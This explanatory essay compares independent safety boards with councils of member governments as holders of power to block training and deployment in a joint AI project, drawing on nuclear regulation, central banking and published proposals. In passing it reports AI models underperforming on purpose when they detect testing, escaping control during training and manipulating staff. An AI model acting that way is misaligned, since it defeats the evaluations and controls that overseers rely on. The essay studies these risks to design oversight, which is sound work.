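# Independent safety boards or member states: who should be able to block training and deployment in a joint AI project

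## What blocking power is and who could hold it

In a joint AI project, several governments fund and oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Proposals for such projects usually aim to prevent a race in which developers cut corners for fear of their rivals, or to keep any single country from controlling the most capable systems. A joint project would sometimes need to stop a training run or a deployment. Blocking power is the authority to do this, either by refusing approval beforehand or by ordering a halt once work has begun.

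A training run produces an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, in a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. Deployment means using the trained model, either inside the project (for example, to write code for its successor) or outside it. Two kinds of body could hold the power to block training or deployment. A safety board consists of experts who decide without instructions from a government or the developer. In a council of member states, representatives vote as their governments instruct.

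Suppose a project with nine member governments has finished a model and wants to train the next one with ten times the computing power, a step known as scaling. Some of its engineers have found that the current model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, and they expect a larger model to hide more. Others have read the same transcripts and blame poorly designed tests. The same worry appears in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which cites evidence that models can distinguish testing from real use and warns that they may underperform on purpose.

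Whether a body blocks a training run depends on its voting rule as well as its members' views. Suppose the safety board's five members split three to two in favour of a run, and the council's nine governments split six to three in favour. If the board decides by simple majority, the run goes ahead, but if four of the five must agree, it doesn't. If the council decides by a two-thirds majority, six votes are just enough, but if every government holds a veto, any one of the three objectors can stop the run. If the project needs approval from both bodies, and the board needs four votes, the run is blocked whatever the council decides. Weighting the votes can also change the result. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks), would give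 the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone.

### Refusals, halts, advice and defaults

Refusing approval is much easier than ordering a halt. A refusal happens at a checkpoint, a stage that the project may not pass without approval (nuclear regulators call it a hold point). The developers typically bring a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument fails, the holder of blocking power only has to withhold a signature. A halt requires someone to notice the problem while the computation is running, someone with authority to believe them, and someone to reach the machines. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the datacentre off outside networks for security, which rules out a remote off switch, so even a presidential order would have to go through a designated person inside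 the project. Restarting a stopped run can also require approval, in which case whoever controls the restart controls how long the halt lasts.

Some bodies with "safety" in their names can do neither. In the United States, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities, but it has weaker powers than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which makes binding rules for commercial reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but needn't accept them. Advice isn't blocking power, though it can still matter, especially when published, since a minister who ignores a warning may have to answer for it later. The Scaling and Deployment Board in *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is also advisory, despite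 its name.

An override is a rule that lets one body reverse another's decision, usually by a larger majority. It makes a binding decision closer to an advisory one. If two thirds of the council could override the board in the example above, the six governments in favour would have exactly enough votes to do so, and the board's refusal would only cause a delay and a public argument.

A safety case for deployment can draw on tests of the finished model, while one for a training run has to extrapolate from smaller models. This seems to be a reason to concentrate blocking power on deployment, but Hastings-Woodhouse points to dangers that come earlier: thieves could steal the weights of a model that only the staff use, the staff could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable system might escape human control before its training ends. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and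 Dennis, 2023) rejects after-the-fact evaluation on similar grounds, because advanced systems might improve rapidly during training. A project that needs permission only to release a model can also train it freely and use it in-house to speed up work on the next one, unless somebody has to approve internal deployment too.

The default outcome is what happens if nobody reaches a decision, and it can matter more than who sits on the board. In the earlier example, five experts split three to two in favour of a run. With the same experts and the same evidence, the run is blocked if it needs four votes to start, but goes ahead if it takes four votes to stop it. Defaults also apply when a seat is vacant, a meeting lacks a quorum or the safety case arrives late. A default to proceed gives developers a reason to stall the overseer and tell it little, while a default to stop lets a government hold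 up the project for unrelated reasons just by keeping the overseer from deciding.

A voting rule doesn't by itself determine whether training is allowed when the parties deadlock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a change fails unless the United States and China both agree. Deadlock preserves the ban on large training runs because the treaty starts with that ban, but the same rule would have kept those runs legal if the treaty had started by permitting them.

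### The two errors

Any holder of blocking power can make two mistakes: approving something dangerous and blocking something safe. Rules that reduce one tend to increase the other. For illustration, suppose each of the five board members judges independently and is wrong 30 percent of the time, whether the run is dangerous or safe. (Nobody knows the real rates.) The chance that the board errs depends on how many votes approval requires.

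| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous run | Chance of blocking a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

These figures overstate the board's reliability, because real experts do not err independently. If all five read the same test results, and the model underperformed on those tests, they would probably all be wrong, and requiring a fourth or fifth vote would help little.

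How cautious the rule should be depends on how much harm each error would do. Suppose *p* is the probability that the run is dangerous, *D* is the loss from going ahead with a dangerous run, and *B* is the loss from blocking a safe one. On a simple comparison of expected losses, going ahead is better only if *p* × *D* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, so *p* must be below *B* / (*B* + *D*). The cutoff is 1 percent if a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, and 0.1 percent if it would be 999 times as bad.

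Expertise bears mostly on *p*. *B* and *D* depend on how much people value medical advances, a lead over a rival state or a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and AI researchers have no special standing on those questions. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that similarly separates risk assessment, which tries to describe a danger accurately, from risk management, which involves value judgements about what to give up to reduce it. So the argument for a safety board is strongest on *p*, and the argument for governments on *B* and *D*. In practice one body often handles both tasks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designs to show that large core meltdowns would occur less than once in 10,000 years, a threshold that already includes a judgement about how much safety is worth.

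A wrongly blocked run can usually go ahead a few months later, with some loss from the delay, whereas a catastrophe after a wrong approval may be permanent. But a disaster can be traced to the people who approved the run, while blocking a safe model leaves no evidence of the mistake. An overseer worried about its reputation may therefore refuse too often. A government watching a rival catch up is tempted to approve too often.

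### Expert bodies that belong to the state

The regulators with the most experience of blocking dangerous technology are mostly both expert bodies and parts of the state, so the choice is not between scientists and the state. The president nominates the five commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Senate confirms them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, chosen in the same way. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety and allows no more than three from one political party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, is part of the US Department of Transportation.

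An independent board differs from a branch of government in how far ministers can direct it. A minister might be able to order a particular approval, or only to set general policy, or only to appoint new members when terms expire. Control over budgets and dismissals also matters, and may matter more. Two boards with the same expertise and legal powers could behave very differently if a minister can dismiss the members of one of them immediately after an unwelcome vote.

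A joint project complicates this, because its board would answer to several governments. That might protect the board, since no single minister could give it orders. It might also turn the board into a second council, with each member looking after the country that nominated them. The governments would not be equals in practice, whatever the voting rules, because the host country has police and courts that can reach the computers on its territory.

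A board can also depend on the developer. An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. This could happen even to a board that is fully independent of ministers, if its members came from the project's laboratories or hoped to work there next.

### What the published designs provide

No joint frontier AI project exists, so nobody has observed how any of these arrangements would work in one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) maps the tasks that international bodies might take on and lists no existing international effort to develop frontier AI. The closest parallels it names for joint safety research are the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER.

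Europe has talked most about building an AI version of CERN. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos complain that the Commission uses the name for lesser initiatives, and they ask a coalition of states to build one that deserves it. CFG reported in early 2025 that the EU capped computing investment at €400 million for each of its "AI factories", enough for about 5,000 leading chips, while private developers were building clusters of more than 100,000. Because no such joint project exists yet, the evidence on blocking power has to come from proposed designs and from institutions that resemble one in some respect, such as nuclear regulators, treaty bodies and the safety committees of AI companies.

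The designs differ in what they would set up as well as in who could say no.

| Design | What it would create | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC), 2023 | One multinational developer with a worldwide monopoly | Left open |
| CFG, 2025 | A European-led joint laboratory | A board of government representatives approves major scaling and release decisions; experts advise |
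| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | A project run by the US government alone | An expert board must approve each checkpoint by supermajority; technical staff and the president can order a halt |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A treaty to halt advanced AI, with no joint project | The treaty bans the largest runs; the US and China can each veto decisions of its technical body |
| Forethought, 2026 | A US-led project with allied founding members | Deployment needs two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders; all founders can reach kill switches |

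Only one of the five designs has a strong expert board, and that design has a single government behind it. Where several governments take part, the proposals either give the decision to those governments or leave open who makes it. None of the five gives an expert board binding power over a project that many states own, which is the arrangement that advocates of an independent board would need. This may be partly because the work is at an early stage. The Forethought note, for example, describes itself as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

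MAGIC is the hardest of the five to place. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a treaty that would make it the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. They suggest limiting everyone else's training runs to 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues chose the same limit for their ban, and estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many. MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023, and try to make them interpretable and provably safe. They would build more capable models only if they met this very high standard of proof. Otherwise, MAGIC would by default stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

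Hausenloy and colleagues say much more about who would block outsiders than about who would block MAGIC itself. Signatory governments would make cloud-computing companies prevent any run above the limit, and would restrict exports of advanced chips. For MAGIC, the proposal calls for constant oversight, with methods for aborting training at signs of dangerous capabilities, but it names no board, council or vote to decide what counts as a sign. It mentions a monitoring agency that would check that researchers follow the best safety techniques, but doesn't give the agency power to stop a run. It also doesn't say who would verify that results pose no safety risk before release, or who would judge when the systems are safe enough for research to move from narrow scientific tools to general-purpose AI.

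This short paper also sets aside the legal detail of the worldwide ban, so the omission is understandable, but it matters once engineers disagree. Under MAGIC's rule, the project could not start the run with ten times the computing power without proof of safety. The engineers who blame clumsy tests might say that the proof is good enough, and their colleagues would say that it isn't. The drafters of the treaty would still have to decide whose reading determines whether the run starts.

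## The case for an independent safety board

The stronger argument for letting a safety board block training and deployment is that governments may become less cautious over time. A government that sincerely favours caution when it helps to found the project may find it much less attractive a few years later, with a rival close behind. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to give the decision away at the start. Experts on a board would also understand the evidence better than ministers, but ministers can hire experts to advise them, so this is mostly an argument for listening to experts.

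### Why a cautious government might tie its own hands

Suppose that going ahead with a training run is worth 4 units to the host country and carries an expected loss of 5 from accidents and misuse. The net value is −1, so the government prefers to stop. Then a rival state starts a similar run. Falling behind would mean a loss of 3 units for the host country, so going ahead is now worth 7. The expected loss from accidents and misuse is still 5, but the net value has risen to +2, so the government approves the run.

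The government isn't obviously making a mistake, because its circumstances changed and a board that kept refusing would leave the country worse off by 2. Advocates of a board need a reason to trust the earlier judgement over the later one.

One such reason is that the rival's behaviour may depend on what it expects the host to do. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the current situation can end up worse off than one that follows a rule. This holds even if its goals never change and it knows the effects of its actions, because other people act on their forecasts of what it will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once houses exist, protecting them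 will be the best policy, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

A rival state could make a similar forecast about the host. With the numbers above, and assuming the host can see what the rival does, the host's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival stops | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Host stops | 0 | −3 |
| Host goes ahead | −1 | −1 |

If the rival has the same payoffs, each side prefers to stop when it expects the other to stop, and to go ahead when it expects the other to go ahead. Mutual suspicion alone could therefore start a race, even though both sides prefer a payoff of 0 to −1. If the host visibly cannot approve a dangerous run, the rival has less reason to be suspicious.

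Giving the decision to a board is still risky for the host, since the rival may go ahead anyway. Suppose the rival goes ahead with probability *q* when the host keeps the decision. The host then follows and loses 1, so its expected loss is *q*. If a board that always refuses lowers the probability to *r*, the host loses 3 whenever the rival goes ahead, for an expected loss of 3*r*. The board therefore leaves the host better off only if *r* is less than a third of *q*. For example, a 60 percent chance that the rival goes ahead would have to fall below 20 percent. The condition is easier to meet if the rival's run also endangers the host. If that danger adds 5 to the host's loss in both cases, the expected losses become 6*q* and 8*r*, and any reduction of more than a quarter is enough. Nobody knows these probabilities, and a rival that doesn't believe the board is independent won't react to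 it.

The figure of 7 may also be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for the incautious development of the atomic bomb. She adds that Western observers have at times overestimated China's progress in AI. Governments are likely to estimate a rival's position least accurately when they fear the rival most, which is also when they would most want to overrule a refusal.

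The 7 is the host country's gain from staying ahead, and other members of a joint project may share the danger without sharing that gain. If the run imposes an expected loss of 5 on them as well as on the host, and brings them nothing, the total for the whole group is 7 − 10, or −3. A council in which the other members can outvote the host would handle this problem about as well as a board would, unless the rivalry alarms most of them at once.

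### Why experts rather than a rule

Kydland and Prescott argued for rules, but an expert board exercises discretion. The St. Louis Fed explainer *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") from rules that prescribe different actions depending on the circumstances. The fixed limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose is close to the first kind. A conditional rule for AI would list dangerous capabilities and require the project to stop when tests detect one.

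Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop a list like this, but she finds that AI companies' existing lists often leave out the tests, or the scores on those tests, that would trigger a halt. Until someone can write the rule precisely, somebody has to judge when to halt, and it is difficult to allow that judgement without losing the commitment to halt.

One solution is to appoint people who are more cautious than the government. Kenneth Rogoff proposed this for monetary policy in 1985, recommending a "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Suppose the members of a safety board count every unit of expected loss as 1.5 units. They would count the run's expected loss of 5 as 7.5, so they would refuse the run if its benefit were 7 but approve it if the benefit were 8. A flat ban would block it in both cases.

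Dal Bó's *Supermajority voting rules* starts from Rogoff's proposal and offers another solution: a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule, which can serve as a commitment device and still leave some room to respond to surprises. This is awkward for advocates of an independent board, since a council of governments could adopt such a rule too. Their best reply is probably that fear of a rival would spread among allies. In the example with nine governments, six votes might be hard to find in an ordinary year but easy to find in the week after a rival's announcement.

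In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the same reasoning to institutions. He argued that democracies need "non-majoritarian" institutions, such as regulators and central banks, which electoral majorities don't directly control.

Central banks are the most familiar case. In Kydland and Prescott's model, a government can push unemployment below its natural rate only by causing more inflation than people expect. But people know the government is tempted to do this, so they expect the extra inflation, and the country gets higher inflation with no additional jobs. A government that had no power to inflate would do better, and letting a central bank set interest rates without instructions from ministers approximates this.

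It's less clear how much we can learn about AI from central banks. A country with an independent central bank might have low inflation because of the bank, or because its voters hate inflation and would have elected governments that kept it low anyway. Those voters would have favoured an independent bank for the same reason, so a simple comparison between countries cannot separate the two explanations.

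A safety board's job also differs from a central bank's. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see roughly how a central bank is doing, and the bank can correct a bad decision at its next meeting. A safety board's successes would be disasters that didn't happen, and some of its errors would be permanent. A central bank also carries out its own decisions, while a safety board would need other people to stop the computers. Central banks are therefore decent evidence that democracies will delegate an important decision, but weak evidence that an AI safety board would make good decisions.

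### Keeping the regulator apart from the promoter

A second argument depends only on governments owning the project, so unlike the commitment argument, it works even if they never change their minds.

Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to set up a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "effective separation" between its functions and those of any organisation concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The worry is that an official whose career depends on building reactors will tend to read ambiguous evidence in the reactors' favour. Under Article 7, each party's law must forbid operating a plant without a licence and must provide for suspending or revoking licences.

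The member governments of a joint AI project would also be its promoters. They would pay for the datacentres and expect economic and military returns, and ministers who had defended the budget at home would want results. If the same governments also decided whether a model was safe enough to train, they would be inspecting their own investment. They would have some reason to be careful, since their citizens would suffer in a disaster. But a nuclear power company's managers have a similar reason, because they live near its reactors, and the company still isn't allowed to license itself.

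The convention supports a safety board less than this comparison suggests. It requires each state to separate regulation from promotion, which a state could do by putting them in different ministries. Its preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. International supervision is light. The parties report on their own compliance and meet at least every three years to discuss one another's reports. Neighbouring countries that an accident might affect can ask for information about a proposed plant and make their own assessment, but they can't veto the plant.

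The convention also covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, not weapons facilities. A government-owned project to build strategically important AI might resemble a weapons facility more than a power station.

### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a project run by the US government remains the most detailed published design for a board with binding power. An act of Congress would first give the board legal authority to approve or forbid the project's main decisions. Her cautionary example is the Interim Committee, which advised the US president on nuclear matters in 1945. A panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they weren't full members and their recommendations weren't binding. She wants technical experts to make up the board itself. Civilians would lead it, and its members would have the same access to datacentres, information and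 staff as contractors who work on site.

Suppose the run with ten times the computing power came before this board. The technical teams would present their plans and a safety case before pre-training, the long initial computation that produces a raw model. They would return before post-training, in which engineers improve the model's performance in particular areas and add safety features. They would need approval again before anyone used the finished model inside the project, and the board could allow some uses, such as safety research, while refusing others. After that, they would need approval before giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Her list doesn't mention release outside the project, so a joint project that planned to share its models would need to add a checkpoint for that.

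At each checkpoint, the board would need a supermajority to let the project continue, though she doesn't specify how large a supermajority. The teams might try to show that they thoroughly understand the model's internal workings, or offer a mathematical proof that it is safe. They would also need an emergency plan for dangers that appeared after internal deployment. A separate risk-monitoring team would give the board an estimate of the probability of each kind of catastrophe, and the board would decide how much risk is acceptable.

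A series of checkpoints is much stricter than a single one. Under the invented error rates used earlier, a board that needs four votes out of five approves a safe run 53 percent of the time. If the members' errors at the four checkpoints were unrelated, a safe model would pass all four only about 8 percent of the time. If the members made the same errors every time, the figure would stay at 53 percent. The real figure would presumably fall between the two, since each checkpoint brings some new evidence but the members and many of the tests stay the same.

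Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the board would cause delays. She thinks the project should insist on affirmative evidence of safety, but that researchers can't yet produce a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely.

The board would also make the final decision on emergency halts. Any member of the technical staff could stop a run through a designated contact, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams, and a credible concern would reach the board within several more hours. If nobody resolved it sooner, the board would decide whether to restart, again by supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an insider could abuse this power to sabotage the project. The project could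 instead let staff only request a halt, but a very fast-moving danger might not leave time to review the request.

She would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety. It could stop a model, but it would have no say over how the United States used its AI strategically or what it told China after a pause. In the earlier example, the board would consider only the expected loss of 5, so it would have no reason to change its vote if the benefit rose from 4 to 7. The design therefore suits the commitment argument. The separation is not quite complete, as she acknowledges, because members who worry about falling behind might tolerate more risk without noticing.

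### The two nuclear boards

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on two American bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues binding rules and has nearly 3,000 employees to oversee the country's 54 nuclear power plants. Licensing boards within the agency usually handle individual plants, and the commissioners make the final decision in disputes and appeals. The law on the commissioners' appointment doesn't require any particular expertise.

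The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is almost the reverse of the commission. The law requires the board's members to be experts, but the Department of Energy can reject their recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse would combine this board's expertise with the commission's binding power. An AI board could also do more of the work itself than the commissioners do, because it would oversee one central project instead of dozens of plants.

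The United States gave a regulator binding power over commercial reactors but kept the final decision about its own weapons facilities, and there may be a reason for the difference. Two examples from one country can't establish a general pattern. Still, a joint AI project would belong to governments, which makes it more like the weapons facilities, so advocates of a binding board are asking for a power that the United States didn't grant in the more similar case.

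### What changes when several governments create the board

Moving this design from one government to nine would strengthen the commitment in one respect. An act of Congress binds the United States only until Congress and the president repeal it, and they might do so in the same crisis that makes them want to approve a run. A treaty creating the board could require the other members' consent to any change. But treaties usually let a country leave, as the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* does, and the host would still have the computers on its territory after leaving. The host would also need a domestic law making the board's refusal binding on the people who operate the machines.

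A mandate that needs nine governments' consent to change might be hard to update as the science changes. Political scientists often assume that giving more parties a veto makes policies more durable but less adaptable. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* (2010), a paper on how political institutions affect policy over time, disputes this, arguing that some countries may have both more credibility and more adaptability than others. The number of vetoes matters, but so do the relationships between the parties over time, so nine governments that expect to keep working together might manage to revise the mandate without destroying it.

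Member states would first have to agree to bind themselves, though. In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici ask whether a group whose members' preferences and power change with events can agree on a commitment that would rescue it from a bad outcome. The answer depends on how power is distributed, and the group may fail to agree even when a commitment would be valuable. In an AI project, a government that expects to be the leading member in five years has less reason to give up its future influence than one that expects to be weak.

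Appointments would be harder too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the nuclear boards, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but nine governments have no shared president or senate. They could give each government a seat, but this would nearly recreate the council. Or they could jointly elect five members from a list drawn up by several national academies, which would leave at least four countries without a national on the board.

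If every appointment needed unanimous consent, one government could keep seats empty. Suppose two of the five seats are vacant. If approval always takes four votes, the three remaining members can't approve anything, and the government that blocked the appointments has stopped the project without a vote on safety. If approval instead takes four fifths of the sitting members, the three can approve a run only if they all agree, and a government that wants the run gains by blocking the appointment of a sceptic. The drafters could avoid both problems by letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by having the academies fill any seat that the governments leave vacant too long.

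The governments might also disagree about who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how much risk they saw. A government in a hurry could therefore nominate distinguished machine-learning researchers while a cautious one nominated safety specialists, and both could truthfully say they had chosen experts. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers candidates with specific knowledge of catastrophic risks, from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety independently of the large developers. A single government would make this choice through domestic politics, but the governments in a joint project might have to settle it in the treaty.

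Board members would need security clearance for access to some of the host country's most sensitive facilities, and the host's security services might refuse to clear a particular foreign expert. Unless the treaty prevents this, the host would have an informal veto over appointments.

### Proposals from the heads of AI companies

In mid-2026 the heads of two leading AI developers called for national bodies that could keep dangerous models off the market. Their proposals show what AI companies say they would accept, and how they would separate expert judgement from legal power.

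In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to these four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

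A more detailed framework published alongside the essay (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It gives legislators several options for enforcement. Under one, the agency could intervene only after specific violations, not on its own assessment of the danger. For example, it could act if a required evaluation was missing, or if the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Another option would require the agency to seek a court order.

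These limits guard against arbitrary regulators, but they make the agency different from Hastings-Woodhouse's board, whose members would judge the safety case for themselves. Her project cannot proceed until the board approves, whereas under Anthropic's enforcement options deployment generally continues until the agency or a court intervenes. If the evaluators were fooled, an agency that could not act on its own judgment would have to allow deployment. Anthropic's proposal still goes further than one OpenAI made eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block deployment.

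In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates US securities firms. Those firms fund it, and the government oversees it. AI companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the dangers became serious enough.

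Hassabis writes that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based partly on an interview with him, describes a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Most of the money would come from industry, which creates a risk of industry capture. Hassabis justifies this funding by saying the body needs to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

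Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has criticised the reliance on voluntary compliance. He thinks comparable international standards bodies worked because countries that ignored them faced real penalties, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that private evaluators can never replace the government's authority to act. Both points favour a board with a legal mandate, like Hastings-Woodhouse's, over one that depends on the companies' cooperation.

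Neither company head proposes anything like a joint project. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's framework gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach their markets. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Both proposals also leave ultimate authority with the US government, either through its own agency or through oversight of a private one. They therefore lend some support to expert testing whose results have consequences, but less to a board that several governments create but none can instruct.

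The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's agency as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would lose ground to China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints. Queues are a smaller worry for a joint project, because its board would mainly review that project's models. Losing ground to China is a more serious concern. This is the situation in which the benefit of going ahead rises from 4 to 7, and a board that always refuses is then worth having only if it deters the rival enough or if the government has misjudged the race.

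### Nobody elected the board

A board of experts could stop a project that the elected governments of nine countries want to continue. Voters couldn't remove its members, and many would never have heard of them. Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, describes critics who think such bodies promote technocracy at the expense of democracy. Some political scientists argue that these bodies strengthen populists and so contribute to democratic backsliding. Voigt himself thinks they differ too much for a single verdict, and he proposes a way to classify them.

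Advocates can reply that democracies already delegate most decisions. As Maskin and Tirole observe in *The Politician and the Judge*, representatives have more experience and information than the public, and more reason to take trouble over a decision than a citizen whose single vote will hardly affect it. A minister with an afternoon to spend on a safety case of several hundred pages is in a similar position to that citizen, and might reasonably pass the decision to someone who can study it for a month. But voters can dismiss the minister but not the board, so the governments have to put democratic control somewhere else.

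Supporters of an independent board would have elected governments decide in its mandate which activities need approval, how much risk is acceptable, how long members serve and what the board must publish. The board would then apply the governments' standard to each training run, much as a judge applies a law that parliament has passed. On this view, a board that refuses a run is carrying out what the governments decided at the founding, even if they now dislike the result.

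This reply doesn't fully work for Hastings-Woodhouse's design, because she would let the board set the acceptable level of risk. That choice involves value judgements, which AI researchers have no special standing to make. A joint project could fix this fairly easily by having the governments set the limit, for example a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per run, and leaving the board to judge whether a run stays within it. The board would still have a lot of discretion, since estimates of such a small probability could easily differ by a factor of 100.

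The governments would also need a way to amend the mandate, or the founding governments would bind all later ones. But if a simple majority could amend it overnight, they could raise the acceptable risk whenever the board refused approval, and the mandate would not constrain them. A compromise might require two thirds of the governments to approve an amendment, publish it, and wait a year before it took effect. They could then revise their tolerance for risk after an election or a public debate, but not as an immediate reaction to a rival's new model.

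## The case for the member states

Under that compromise, nine elected governments could be unable for a year to start a training run they all wanted. Supporters of state control would have a council of member states decide, with experts advising it. They can accept that experts understand safety cases better than ministers do, because their argument is about who answers for the decision and who must deal with its consequences.

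### Who answers for the decision

A minister can lose office for approving a dangerous training run, or for blocking a useful model if voters find out what they missed. Ministers therefore have some reason to worry about both errors, while a board whose mandate covers only safety has less reason to worry about delay. Elections can't undo a permanent catastrophe, but voters can punish a government for near misses, secrecy and expensive delays.

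This argument recently prevailed in American law. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress could not prevent a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and they overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Ballotpedia quotes Chief Justice Roberts as reasoning that such officials are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them.

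However, the Court voted five to four to uphold the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, because the country's founders believed that monetary policy should be free of political interference, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Advocates of a safety board would say that stopping a training run is more like setting interest rates than enforcing trade law. The ruling can't settle this, because the justices were interpreting the US Constitution, not judging which kind of body makes better decisions.

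Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to think accountability matters more for AI than for trade. Whoever builds artificial general intelligence first must decide whose instructions it follows, and by default the project's governing board would have the last word. If the system then improved very quickly, the project might be able to raise an army or disarm other powers before anyone could respond, which would in effect make it a world government. Forethought prefers governments to a company in that position, because nobody designed or tested company boards for political power. It prefers several governments to one, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian.

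Forethought holds these conclusions weakly, and it compares governments with companies, not with expert boards. A board that can only refuse approval could still abuse its position, for example by withholding approval until the project changed something unrelated to safety, but it couldn't use the system against anyone. So the prospect of a world government is mainly a reason for governments to direct the project, and a weaker reason for them to be the only ones who can block training and deployment.

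A further problem is that member governments do not answer to everyone who bears the risk, since a catastrophe could kill people in countries that never joined. Forethought accepts that its coalition would represent only hundreds of millions of the world's 8 billion people, but it thinks that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than including everyone else. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that a strong leader or the military would govern well, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. That may be a good reason to keep some governments off the council. But someone in Brazil cannot vote out the Dutch government or dismiss a safety board, and might prefer experts who count every death equally over ministers who mostly count deaths among their own citizens.

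### Paying for a project that one can't stop

CFG estimates that its joint European laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for datacentres. A finance minister who is asked to contribute a tenth of that would want to know who could stop the project if it went wrong.

In most joint ventures, a dissatisfied member can leave. CFG notes that CERN's member countries commit to funding it for at least seven years, after which they can in theory withdraw. A country that left an AI project would save its future contributions but lose its vote, and an accident could still harm its citizens. Governments therefore have more reason to insist on the power to block training and deployment before joining an AI project than to insist on similar power before joining a physics laboratory.

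But each government has to grant the others the same right to block runs. Suppose each of nine governments independently objects to 10 percent of training runs. If any one of them can veto a run, the project loses 61 percent of its runs. If blocking a run takes four objections, it loses less than 1 percent. Real governments' objections would be correlated, so the gap would be smaller, but a right that reassures every member could easily leave the project unable to do much.

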